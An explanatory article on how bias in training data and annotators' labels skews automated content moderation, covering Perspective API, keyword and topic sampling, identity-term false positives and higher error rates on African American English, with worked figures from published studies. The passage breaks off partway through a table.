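# Bias in training data and its effect on automated content moderation

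## From a body of text to a decision about a post

Automated content moderation is the use of software to decide whether an online post stays up, goes to a human reviewer, is shown to fewer people or is removed. Most of this software uses machine learning. Engineers collect examples of text, have people label the abusive ones, and train a model on these examples instead of writing rules for recognising abuse. If this training data contains too much of one kind of speech and too little of another, or if the labels reflect one group's idea of rudeness, the model's decisions about new posts are skewed in the same way. Researchers call this skew bias, and it usually shows up as more mistakes about some people's speech than about other people's.

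Platforms now automate much of this work. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026). Automated moderation is older than the current models. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an article for the digital-rights group EFF, traces its history from spam filters and keyword blacklists to Facebook's use of AI against extremist content, which the company called "fairly recent" in 2017, and then to the 2020 pandemic, when platforms suddenly had fewer human moderators and more posts to moderate.

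### Three kinds of moderator

The simplest automated moderator blocks any post that contains a term from a list of banned terms. It treats a slur the same way in a threat, a quotation or a greeting between friends, and it misses threats made in polite words. A similar method for images and videos is hash matching, in which a platform stores a digital fingerprint of a known file and blocks copies of it. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) gives the example of PhotoDNA, a tool from 2009 for finding known child sexual abuse material.

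A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples to score how likely people are to judge a text abusive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the industry relied for years on such classifiers, which required people to label thousands of examples by hand. These classifiers catch open insults well enough but tend to miss sarcasm and coded language.

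The newest kind is a language model that takes a written policy and a post as input and returns a verdict. Some companies build guard models for this job. The verdict often still depends on a number. For example, ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, produces a probability from the relative weight it gives to the words "Yes" and "No", and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) counts a post as violating when that probability exceeds 0.5. Running a large model on every post is slow and expensive, so platforms often keep it for doubtful cases and let smaller models handle the rest.

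Language models, like many of the older classifiers, learn in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of unlabelled text, mostly from the web. Later training is narrower. A classifier learns from labelled comments, while a conversational model learns from sample answers and then, often, from the scores of a reward model trained on people's preferences. Bias can enter through the way web text uses a word, or through the people who supply the labels and preferences. Kath and colleagues describe tests in which the later phase affected the results. Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, tuned on human preferences, called too many texts abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, trained on written instructions with examples, called too few.

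### The path of one post

A reader might type "I am a gay man" under an article in a newspaper that checks comments with Perspective API. This free toxicity classifier comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and other companies' software can call it over the internet.

An automated check of a post relies on examples collected years earlier. The datasets on Jigsaw's *Research* page include about 160,000 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, and about two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. About 5,000 crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks online, then labeled the Wikipedia comments by rating their toxicity.

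Training fits a model to these pairs of comment and label. A computer runs a comment through the model, compares the output with the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this across the whole collection. Nobody gives the model a definition of an insult, so it relies on whatever combination of words and phrases best separated toxic from non-toxic comments in that sample.

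When the reader presses the button, the newspaper's software sends the text to Perspective and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Conversation AI, the research project that built the models, describes the score as a measure of how similar the text is to comments that people called toxic. The model has no information about the author, the person addressed or the earlier comments, and it scores only the first 501 characters (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026). A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten readers would object, because Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section.

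A threshold determines which scores lead to a comment's rejection. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* page documents an add-on for comment sections that warns the writer and rejects any comment scoring above the threshold, which is 0.8 unless the publisher changes it. At that setting, the add-on rejects a comment that scores 0.81 but not one that scores 0.79. If Perspective takes longer than 300 milliseconds to respond, the add-on skips the check. Hartmann and colleagues report that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it contained an identity term, a word that names a social group.

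Rejecting a post is only one possible action. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that could send a post to a human reviewer at lower confidence and remove it automatically only at very high confidence. Other classifiers place a warning screen over graphic images.

Finally, the writer may appeal the decision. Appeals also matter to the platform, which otherwise has little evidence that it removed a post wrongly. In practice, they can be ineffective. In the second part of its series, EFF reports that researchers studying Arabic-language moderation found that paths to remedy "have all but collapsed".

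### Perspective API and its retirement

Much of the evidence on biased moderation comes from tests of Perspective, because outsiders could query it for free. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw released the tool in February 2017 and was then testing it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017).

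The Times's experience shows why publishers wanted Perspective. Jigsaw's *Case Studies* reports that the newspaper had enough moderators to open comments on only about 10% of its articles, and that it tripled that number after adopting a tool it had built with the Perspective team. The scores helped human moderators sort comments faster, a milder use than automatic rejection. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that Perspective has over 1,000 partners, covers 18 languages and is used almost two billion times a day. Hartmann and colleagues report a lower peak of 500 million requests a day, but their figure comes from a 2021 Jigsaw source.

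The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this sort. Jigsaw handled requests for use and for larger quotas until February 2026, and it offers users no direct help to move to another service. The closure also makes old questions harder for researchers to settle. Jigsaw never documented who the live model's annotators were or what instructions they followed, so outsiders could measure a disparity in the scores but not trace its cause.

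### Counting the mistakes

A moderation system produces a false positive when it flags a permitted post and a false negative when it misses a violating one. Which posts it gets wrong matters as much as how many, as differences in dialect show.

Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that schools and publishers treat as the norm. African American English (AAE) is a variety that many Black Americans speak, and many speakers switch between the two. AAE has its own consistent grammar. For example, "she be working" means that she works regularly, whereas "she working" means that she is at work now. The choice between them follows a rule that SAE lacks and is not a mistake in SAE. AAE also has words and phrases that speakers use with each other in a friendly way but that an outsider may take for abuse.

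The table gives invented counts for 10,000 posts, of which one in ten breaks the rules.

| Posts | Permitted, left up | Permitted, flagged (false positives) | Violating, flagged | Violating, missed (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE (9,000) | 7,695 | 405 | 720 | 180 |
| AAE (1,000) | 765 | 135 | 90 | 10 |
| All (10,000) | 8,460 | 540 | 810 | 190 |

The false positive rate, the share of permitted posts that the system flags, is 5% in SAE (405 of 8,100) and 15% in AAE (135 of 900). The false negative rate, the share of violating posts that it misses, is 20% in SAE and 10% in AAE. Across all posts, the two rates are 6% and 19%, which don't show that the system flags permitted AAE posts at three times the rate of permitted SAE posts.

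A single figure for quality can mislead in other ways. Kayyali warns that a platform may call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several measures. The system in the table is right about 92.7% of posts (accuracy) and catches 81% of violating posts (recall), but only 60% of the posts it flags break a rule (precision). Platforms have often put their own error rate at 10 to 20%. Kayyali thinks such errors are highly unlikely to fall evenly on all users, because companies built these tools largely around average users in rich countries.

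### What "neutral" can mean

Someone who calls a dataset or a moderation system neutral may mean that it contains no record of anyone's race, religion or sexuality. Many collections of comments contain no such record, but this gives less protection against bias than it seems to, because text carries traces of its author. Even without a column for race, a model can give "she be working" a higher toxicity score if sentences like it were more often labelled toxic in training. Without that column, nobody can fill in the first two rows of the table either, which leaves only the totals, and those look reassuring.

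Ignoring the group can itself cause errors when the same words mean different things to different people. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a project on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago. The researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts, and some lines that would sound aggressive elsewhere turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper. A model given only the text would assign those lines the same score whether they were lyrics or threats.

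"Neutral" may also mean that nobody set out to discriminate. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's law article "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (2016) is one origin of the modern argument that good intentions are not enough, because a model can reproduce past prejudice, or the gaps in a dataset, without anyone intending it. Perspective's developers, for example, found that the model did well on test data and, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, also checked the human raters' labels for accuracy. Users still found false positives on comments with identity terms.

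The remaining sense is that one rule applies to everybody. When staff complained in November 2026 about Meta's automated moderation, the company replied that everyone is "subject to the same set of rules", a statement that Harrison Dupré quotes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). A little notation shows how far this goes. For a group *g* and a threshold *t*,

FPR(*g*) = P(score > *t*, given that the post is permitted and comes from group *g*).

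A common rule sets the same threshold *t* for everyone, but the false positive rate also depends on how the model scores each group's permitted posts. If it tends to give higher scores to permitted posts by AAE speakers, more of them will exceed *t*. The rates are equal only if the same share of each group's permitted posts scores above *t*. Leaving group membership out of the model, having good intentions and holding *t* constant do not ensure this. Meta added that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "on average". That may be true, but an average, like the bottom row of the table, combines the groups and doesn't show how error rates differ between them.

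A group whose members break the rules more often should expect more correct flags. Those extra violations do not directly raise the group's false positive rate, which is calculated only from permitted posts. They can raise it indirectly if the model learns in training to associate a dialect or an identity term with abuse, and then flags harmless posts that use the same words.

### Where the skew enters

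Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "the data is biased" because it treats data as fixed and hides the process that produced it. Their framework identifies seven sources of harm in producing the data and in building and using the model. Three of them concern the data.

Historical bias arises when the state of the world leads a model to produce harmful results, even if the data are perfectly sampled and measured. For example, Kayyali writes that platforms trained classifiers for terrorist content on material connected with organisations that the United States designates as terrorist, a list without far-right groups. Even with flawless samples and labels, such a model would concentrate on the organisations that one government had named. After Google began to use machine learning against extremist videos in 2017, civil society groups saw human rights documentation disappear from YouTube.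 By April 2019, 13% of the videos that the Syrian Archive had preserved were no longer publicly available there. Kayyali suspects that the training data also contained a disproportionate amount of Arabic, which would be a selection problem as well, and Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the categories overlap.

Representation bias occurs when the sample underrepresents part of the population on which the model will operate. Sampling bias, the more familiar term, strictly means the uneven selection of examples. Perspective's trouble with identity terms is an example of representation bias. According to Google, a second audit of the training set showed that most of the comments naming a race, religion or gender were toxic. The set had too few ordinary sentences in which people mention who they are.

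Measurement bias occurs when the recorded label is a poor proxy for what developers want to detect. With human labels it is often called label bias, and Suresh and Guttag include the prejudices of crowd annotators in this category. For example, Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity for Perspective requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme required only one of these conditions, so a blunt remark that would drive nobody away could enter the training data as toxic.

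The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, a function *s* picks the sample from the population and a function *t* (here a measuring step, not a threshold) turns the true answer into a recorded label. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *t*. In their example, an imaginary medical researcher has a model that misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she adds records of more women. A co-worker tries the same remedy on a hiring model that underrates women and sees no change, because the labels are human ratings that already undervalue women. A platform that adds thousands of AAE posts to its training set will have the co-worker's problem if the people labelling them mistake the dialect for rudeness.

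## How the posts in a training set are chosen

Abuse is rare, so a random sample of posts contains very little of it. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three annotators label each one. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The 20,000 tweets from India included 430 hateful ones, and the 20,000 from Kenya included 31. At the average rate, a team that wanted 5,000 hateful examples would have to label about 700,000 tweets.

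Few teams can afford to label a random sample large enough to contain many abusive posts, so they look where they expect to find abuse. Some search for slurs or other keywords. Some collect discussions of topics that tend to attract abuse, such as immigration or Islam, and others add posts by people whom a site has already blocked. These methods find more abuse per hour of labelling. They also determine what the harmless examples look like, which affects the model just as much because it learns by contrasting the two.

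### Searching by keyword

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. A team retrieves every post that contains a word from a list of "hate words", then labels as large a random sample as its budget allows. This leaves out hateful posts that use none of the words and includes harmless posts that use one, such as a tweet whose writer asks others not to "call me black no more". The model is therefore trained only on posts that contain a listed word, although most of the posts it will later classify contain none.

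Their alternative, pooling, comes from the evaluation of search engines. They trained five types of model on five existing datasets, ran them all on a large random collection of tweets, and chose at random among the tweets that at least one model had scored above a threshold. Without using a word list, they selected a set of tweets of which 14.1% were hateful, compared with less than 3% on Twitter as a whole. Existing detectors did much worse on this broader collection. Pooling still depends partly on the older choices, because the models used to select the tweets were trained on earlier datasets, some of which began with a keyword search.

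### Topics and authors that stand in for abuse

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compares six widely cited datasets and shows how much searching for posts can distort a dataset. The builders of three used boosted random sampling, the paper's term for taking a random sample and then raising the share of abuse, for example by adding comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The builders of the other three started from chosen topics or search terms.

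*Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) describes the collection that researchers at the time relied on most, about 16,000 tweets gathered by searching for 17 terms likely to occur alongside abuse. Many of the tweets the search returned were about women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football, and sexist remarks were common in those discussions. The collection contained hardly any ordinary talk about football.

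Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with abuse, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a word's frequency in abusive posts to its frequency in all posts. In a nearly random set of tweets from *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018), the top ten words were swear words, insults and slurs. Two of the ten were forms of a slur that many AAE speakers use with each other in a friendly way, which points to a problem with the labels as well as the sampling. In Waseem and Hovy's collection, the top four words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

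A classifier trained on that collection learned the association, and would have done so even if every label had been correct. Wiegand and colleagues gave it 500 new random tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport", and it flagged 70% of them. They read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so the false positive rate was also roughly 70%.

When a few people wrote most of the abusive posts in a training set, a model can also score well by recognising their style or favourite subjects. In this collection, one account wrote 99% of the tweets labelled racist, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of those labelled sexist. Two research groups gave their detectors information about the author and reported good results, but both tested only on this collection.

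The other topic-based collections had similar faults, some more worrying than the football example. In one, nearly 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" was among the best predictors of abuse because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. In a collection from Facebook, common Arabic names such as Nahid correlated strongly with abuse, so a model trained on that collection could treat a person's name as a sign of abuse.

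### Testing a model on other data

These faults stay hidden as long as developers test a model on posts that they set aside from the same collection, since the test posts share the same topics and authors. Wiegand and colleagues therefore trained a model on each collection and tested it on the others. They measured its success with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

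The formula gives the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. The invented system in the previous section had a precision of 60% and a recall of 81%, so its F1 for violating posts is 69%. Its F1 for permitted posts, calculated the same way, is 96%. Macro-F1, which most of these comparisons use, is the plain average of the two, here 82%, so it gives the rare class as much weight as the common one.

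The table shows macro-F1, in per cent, for four of the six collections. Results on the diagonal come from training and testing on the same collection.

| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia, boosted random | Twitter, boosted random | Twitter, keyword search | Facebook, chosen topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, boosted random | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Twitter, boosted random | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
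| Twitter, keyword search | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Facebook, chosen topics | 69.3 | 65.9 | 59.2 | 70.4 |

Classifiers trained on one of the two boosted random collections score almost as well on the other, even though one collection consists of editors' discussions and the other of tweets. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's keyword collection scores 80.5 on that collection but about 61 or lower on the others. Much of its good score on its own collection came from a few words. When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words such as "announcer", about 0.2% of the vocabulary, the score fell to 74.7.

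The comparison has a weakness because the collections differ in source as well as in sampling method. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) removed that difference by applying both sampling methods to the same source. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6% with random selection and 52.0% with selection by topic. On comments from the Civil Comments platform, it was 33.7% and 28.9%. Topic sampling lowered the score in both cases, but changing the source made a bigger difference than changing the method. When they narrowed the topic to posts containing the name "Trump", F1 rose to 38.9%, higher than the 33.7% with random selection. Some of the effect that Wiegand and colleagues attributed to sampling is therefore probably due to the source. This objection doesn't apply to the football test, because both the training posts and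 the new posts came from Twitter.

Random tweets are a harder test for detectors than another academic dataset. Tonneau and colleagues ran publicly available detectors, including Perspective, on their one-day sample and on existing academic datasets. Average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, was 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

The rarity of rule-breaking posts accounts for part of that gap. Suppose the invented system, with its false positive rate of 6%, moves from a site where 10% of posts break the rules to one where 0.7% do. Its error rates stay the same, but its precision drops from 60% to about 9%, because there are now many more permitted posts for each one that breaks the rules. A developer who tests on a dataset enriched with abuse will not see this drop.

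The remaining gap has more to do with which posts the datasets contain. In most of the languages and countries, political hate was much scarcer in academic datasets than in the random tweets, where it made up as much as 66% of all hate in German. Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets of hate in existing datasets with those in their random sample. Detectors did better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve languages and countries). The number of labelled examples was not significantly related to performance. Twelve cases are few, and a correlation does not establish a cause, but the result fits the poor scores for English, which has more labelled data than any other language.

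### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

The previous section mentioned Perspective's trouble with the sentence "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the problem to the training set and tried to repair it. Their toxicity classifier had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages. They counted how often each of 51 identity terms occurred in the toxic comments and in the whole set. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

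Bayes' rule turns these frequencies into the number that matters to a classifier, the probability that a comment is toxic given that it contains the word. It also needs the overall share of toxic comments, which was 9.6% in the held-out test set from the same source:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576.

Of every 100,000 comments, about 9,600 are toxic, and 288 of those (3%) contain "gay". The word appears in 500 comments in total, 212 of them harmless. A comment containing it is therefore toxic 58% of the time, six times the rate for comments in general. Wiegand and colleagues used the logarithm of this ratio to find "football".

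The table repeats the calculation for other terms. The last column is approximate, because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
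| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The 58% figure correctly describes the talk pages, where people often used "gay" as an insult. A model makes a mistake when it applies this figure to a sentence in which nothing else suggests an insult. Dixon and colleagues' neural network could in principle have learned to distinguish the uses. But by the same arithmetic, the whole training set held only about 270 harmless comments with the word, so treating the word itself as a warning sign added little to the model's training error. Jigsaw's slides on the Data Council website give examples of the outcome. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, enough for rejection at the default threshold of the Coral Project's add-on, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

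For the terms most over-represented in toxic comments, Dixon and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, until text containing the term was no more likely to be toxic than text in the set overall. They did this separately for each range of comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. They added 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original set. The only new labelling was a check of 1,000 passages, of which 99.5% were found to be non-toxic.

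They then compared three models: the original, one with the chosen passages, and a control with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, in case any extra text would help. They trained each one ten times to average out chance. The test used 77,000 artificial sentences made by inserting identity terms into fixed phrases, half of them toxic. For each term *t*, they took the distance between the false positive rate on sentences with that term and the overall rate, and added up the distances:

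false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(*t*)|.

A model that treated all the terms alike would score zero for false positives. The original scored 74.13, the control 77.72 and the repaired model 52.94, which is 29% lower than the original. The score for false negatives also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73. The repair barely reduced the model's general quality. On ordinary comments, the chance that it ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one went from 96.0% to 95.9%.

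The experiment is good evidence for the cause, since the chosen passages helped and the same number of random ones did not. But the method is only a partial fix, because more than two thirds of the measured difference remained. The test sentences were also much simpler than real comments, and the method requires someone to list the right words in advance. Wiegand and colleagues suggest using it for "football" and "announcer", but warn that it would not fully fix Waseem and Hovy's collection, because other words there are skewed too.

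Dixon and colleagues also point out that the harm depends on how a site uses the scores. If it removes high-scoring comments, it disadvantages people who write about being gay. If it holds every comment for review and moderators start with the highest scores, the same skew may make harmless comments with the word "gay" appear sooner than others, which benefits the people who wrote them.

### Missing varieties of English

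A developer can fix a missing word by adding sentences that contain it, but a missing dialect is harder to fix because its grammar and spelling can affect every sentence. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that moderation systems flag the ordinary speech of people who use under-represented dialects because it resembles abuse, and miss the abuse aimed at them because it takes forms that the training data lacked. All five moderation systems it tested, including two current guard models, classified harm by the form of the words.

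The widest test across English dialects concerns disinformation, which platforms also moderate by classifier. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) took true and false items from nine existing datasets, nearly all in SAE, and rewrote them in 50 dialects, from Appalachian to Nigerian English. They used a program called Multi-VALUE, which applies 189 grammatical rules. For example, it changes "will join forces" to "finna join forces", a future form found in AAE. They tested 16 detectors on the resulting samples, which numbered about 195,000. Ten detectors were classifiers they trained themselves, and six were small language models they only prompted for a verdict.

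For a dialect *d*, they define the gap as

Δ(*d*) = accuracy on SAE − accuracy on *d*.

A detector that correctly classifies 97% of items in SAE and 95% in Jamaican English has a gap of two percentage points. The reported results are instead changes in macro-F1, with the sign reversed, so a loss is negative.

On human-written text, nine of the ten trained classifiers lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points of F1, averaged across the dialects. The tenth, which had first been trained on tweets about COVID-19, improved by 11.4 points, but only because it had done badly on the SAE originals. On machine-written text, scores rose slightly after the rewriting. Lucas and colleagues think that machine-written text contains statistical traces that remain when the grammar changes, whereas detectors of human disinformation rely on stylistic features that the change disrupts.

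The paper reports a drop of more than 33 percentage points on a mixture of human and machine text, but only for one model, XLM-RoBERTa, which fell from 63.3% to 30.2%. That model was already failing on SAE, so its drop is weak evidence about dialect. RoBERTa's fall from 87.3% to 67.3% is stronger evidence. The other eight trained classifiers moved by less than three points.

Most of the losses are small, but the starting scores were very high. BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 98.1% to 96.6% on human text, so its shortfall from a perfect score grew from 1.9 to 3.4 points. Averages over 50 dialects also hide the worst cases. On rural AAE, BERT lost 1.9 points, while dEFEND, an older detector, fell from 97.5% to 84.4%.

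Lucas and colleagues also examined 31,189 errors that appeared only after the rewriting. In 27,020 of them, the detector flagged a true item as fake. Its confidence exceeded 95% in about four fifths of these false positives, so many would remain even if a platform raised its threshold. Training on dialect text greatly helped some models, and RoBERTa reached 97.1%. On average, though, it raised false positive rates on dialect text to 4.7 points above the SAE level, based on figures partly estimated from F1 scores.

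These results all depend on dialect text generated by rules. In earlier tests of Multi-VALUE, native speakers accepted more than 95% of its output, but in *DIA-HARM* an automated check matched only about a fifth of the changes in human-written text to a documented dialect feature. Some sentences don't look like any real variety of English. In the Newfoundland version of one news item, "people congregate closely" became "persons congregates close". Lucas and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, since real dialect also differs from SAE in vocabulary and conversational habits, which the rules don't change. But the results could also overstate the effect of dialect, if detectors made mistakes on garbled sentences that no speaker would write. Finding out would require disinformation that people originally wrote in these dialects, and Lucas and colleagues know of no such dataset.

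## How annotators' judgements become labels

In many hate speech datasets, crowd-workers label the posts and see little besides the text. Several workers judge each post, and the majority view usually becomes the label.

Majority voting can exaggerate differences of opinion. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of calling a certain harmless tweet offensive, and five of them judge it independently. The chance that at least three call it offensive is

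P = 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.32.

If writing the same message in another dialect raises each annotator's chance of calling it offensive to 60%, a majority of the five will call it offensive 68% of the time. Majority voting nearly doubles the gap between the two versions. The final label is the same whether the vote was three to two or unanimous.

### Inferring the dialect of a tweet

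Twitter records neither the dialect of a tweet nor the race of its author, so the main studies of AAE labels rely on a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor describe in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They started with 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They averaged these shares across each user's tweets and used the averages as a first guess about that user's language.

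The model assumes that each of the four groups has its own word frequencies and that a tweet can mix them. It assigns every word in a tweet to a group *k*, with a probability proportional to

(frequency of the word in group *k*'s language) × (*n*ₖ + 10πₖ) / (*n* + 10).

Here *n* is the number of other words in the tweet, *n*ₖ is how many of them the model currently assigns to group *k*, and πₖ is the group's share of the user's neighbourhood. The neighbourhood therefore counts as much as ten extra words. For a user whose neighbourhood is half Black and whose tweet has ten other words, two of them assigned to the African American group, the second factor is (2 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.35. The model repeats the assignments 300 times, updating the word frequencies as it goes, to estimate the extent to which each tweet is in AAE.

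The categories do capture the dialect. The spelling "talmbout" (talking about) was about 810 times as likely in the African American category as in the others. Habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common in tweets by users the model aligned with African Americans as in tweets by white-aligned users.

The classifier has weaknesses too. It learned from where people tweet, which is better evidence about their neighbours than about them, and its scores correlate only weakly with the race that users report (r = 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Some mismatch is expected because many Black Americans don't tweet in AAE and some other people do. More awkwardly, the words it associates most strongly with African Americans include disguised swear words such as "bxtch" and "axx". A tweet may therefore be classified as AAE partly because of the same word that led annotators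 to call it offensive.

Random mistakes mix the two groups and make any gap between them look smaller, while mistakes connected with swearing make it look larger.

### From labels to classifiers

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) applied the dialect classifier to two widely used sets of labelled tweets. The first, the Hatebase set, contains 24,783 tweets that another team found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms. At least three crowd-workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, from Founta and colleagues, contains about 100,000 tweets, and five workers labelled each one as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

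Tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the Hatebase set (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the Founta set (0.36). The correlation was much weaker for the most serious labels, "hate speech" (−0.06) and "hateful" (0.14). The researchers also removed the tweets containing each word in turn, to see whether a single word produced the result. Almost all the correlations held. The exception was the one for "hateful", which fell to 0.05 without the tweets that used the n-word spelled with a final "a", a form that many Black speakers use harmlessly.

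Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each set and tested it on tweets they had held back. Of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the Hatebase model classified 46.3% as offensive, against 9.0% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta model's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Hatebase model was still more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%), because so many of the AAE tweets in that set were labelled "offensive" that a model could do well by predicting that label nearly every time.

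These false positive rates are measured against the annotators' labels. If annotators called a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the model did the same, the prediction counted as correct, so biased labels would hide some of the model's mistakes.

The next step produced the often-quoted finding that AAE tweets are twice as likely to be labelled offensive. The researchers ran both models on a separate collection of 56 million tweets. On average, the Hatebase model gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive and white-aligned tweets 18.5%. The Founta model's average probabilities for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison assumes the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but did not test it.

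A second comparison used self-reported race instead of the dialect classifier. It covered 5.4 million tweets from survey participants, 374 of them African American and 3,184 white. The Hatebase model's average for "offensive" was 20.0% for African American participants and 13.5% for white participants, a ratio of about 1.5. This figure is more reliable, but treating it as a measure of bias still assumes that the two groups are equally offensive on average.

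Perspective showed the same tendency. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, a score of 95%. But the correlation between its scores and AAE was 0.45 on the Founta tweets and only 0.06 on random tweets. Datasets enriched with abuse can make the link between dialect and toxicity scores look much stronger than it is in tweets generally.

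### Telling annotators the dialect

If annotators misjudge AAE because they don't recognise it, telling them the dialect should change their answers. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, collecting five judgements per tweet in each of three versions of the task. In the control version, 110 workers saw only the text. Another 143 saw the text and its inferred dialect, and 81 saw the text and the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

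| Question | Text only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is this offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

For the first question, both kinds of information produced a clear drop. For the second, only the drop from information about race was statistically significant. The wording of the question mattered about as much as the information did. When given neither kind of information, workers were over 15 percentage points more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them.

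The experiment's instructions did more than name the dialect, which weakens it as evidence of annotator error. They also told workers that certain words, including the n-word with a final "a" and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in African American English (AAE). Some workers may have learned something true about the dialect, while others may have followed the hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise. The experiment also had no independent answer to check the labels against, so the drop in offensive labels could include some tweets that really were abusive.

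### Five datasets, with and without keywords

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber ran a similar test in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets: the Hatebase and Founta sets, Waseem and Hovy's collection, a smaller one labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists, and a harassment set labelled by its creators. They ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets from users who mostly wrote in language that Blodgett's model aligned with African Americans, and on 14.5 million from white-aligned users.

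They then repeated the test twice, first using only tweets that contained the n-word with a final "a", then using only tweets that contained "bitch". If the gap came only from one group using these words more often, it should disappear when every tweet contains the word. The table shows the percentage of tweets that received each label, with black-aligned tweets first in each pair.

| Training set and label | All tweets | With the n-word | With "bitch" |
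|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3 / 4.8 | 14.7 / 10.0 | 96.3 / 94.4 |
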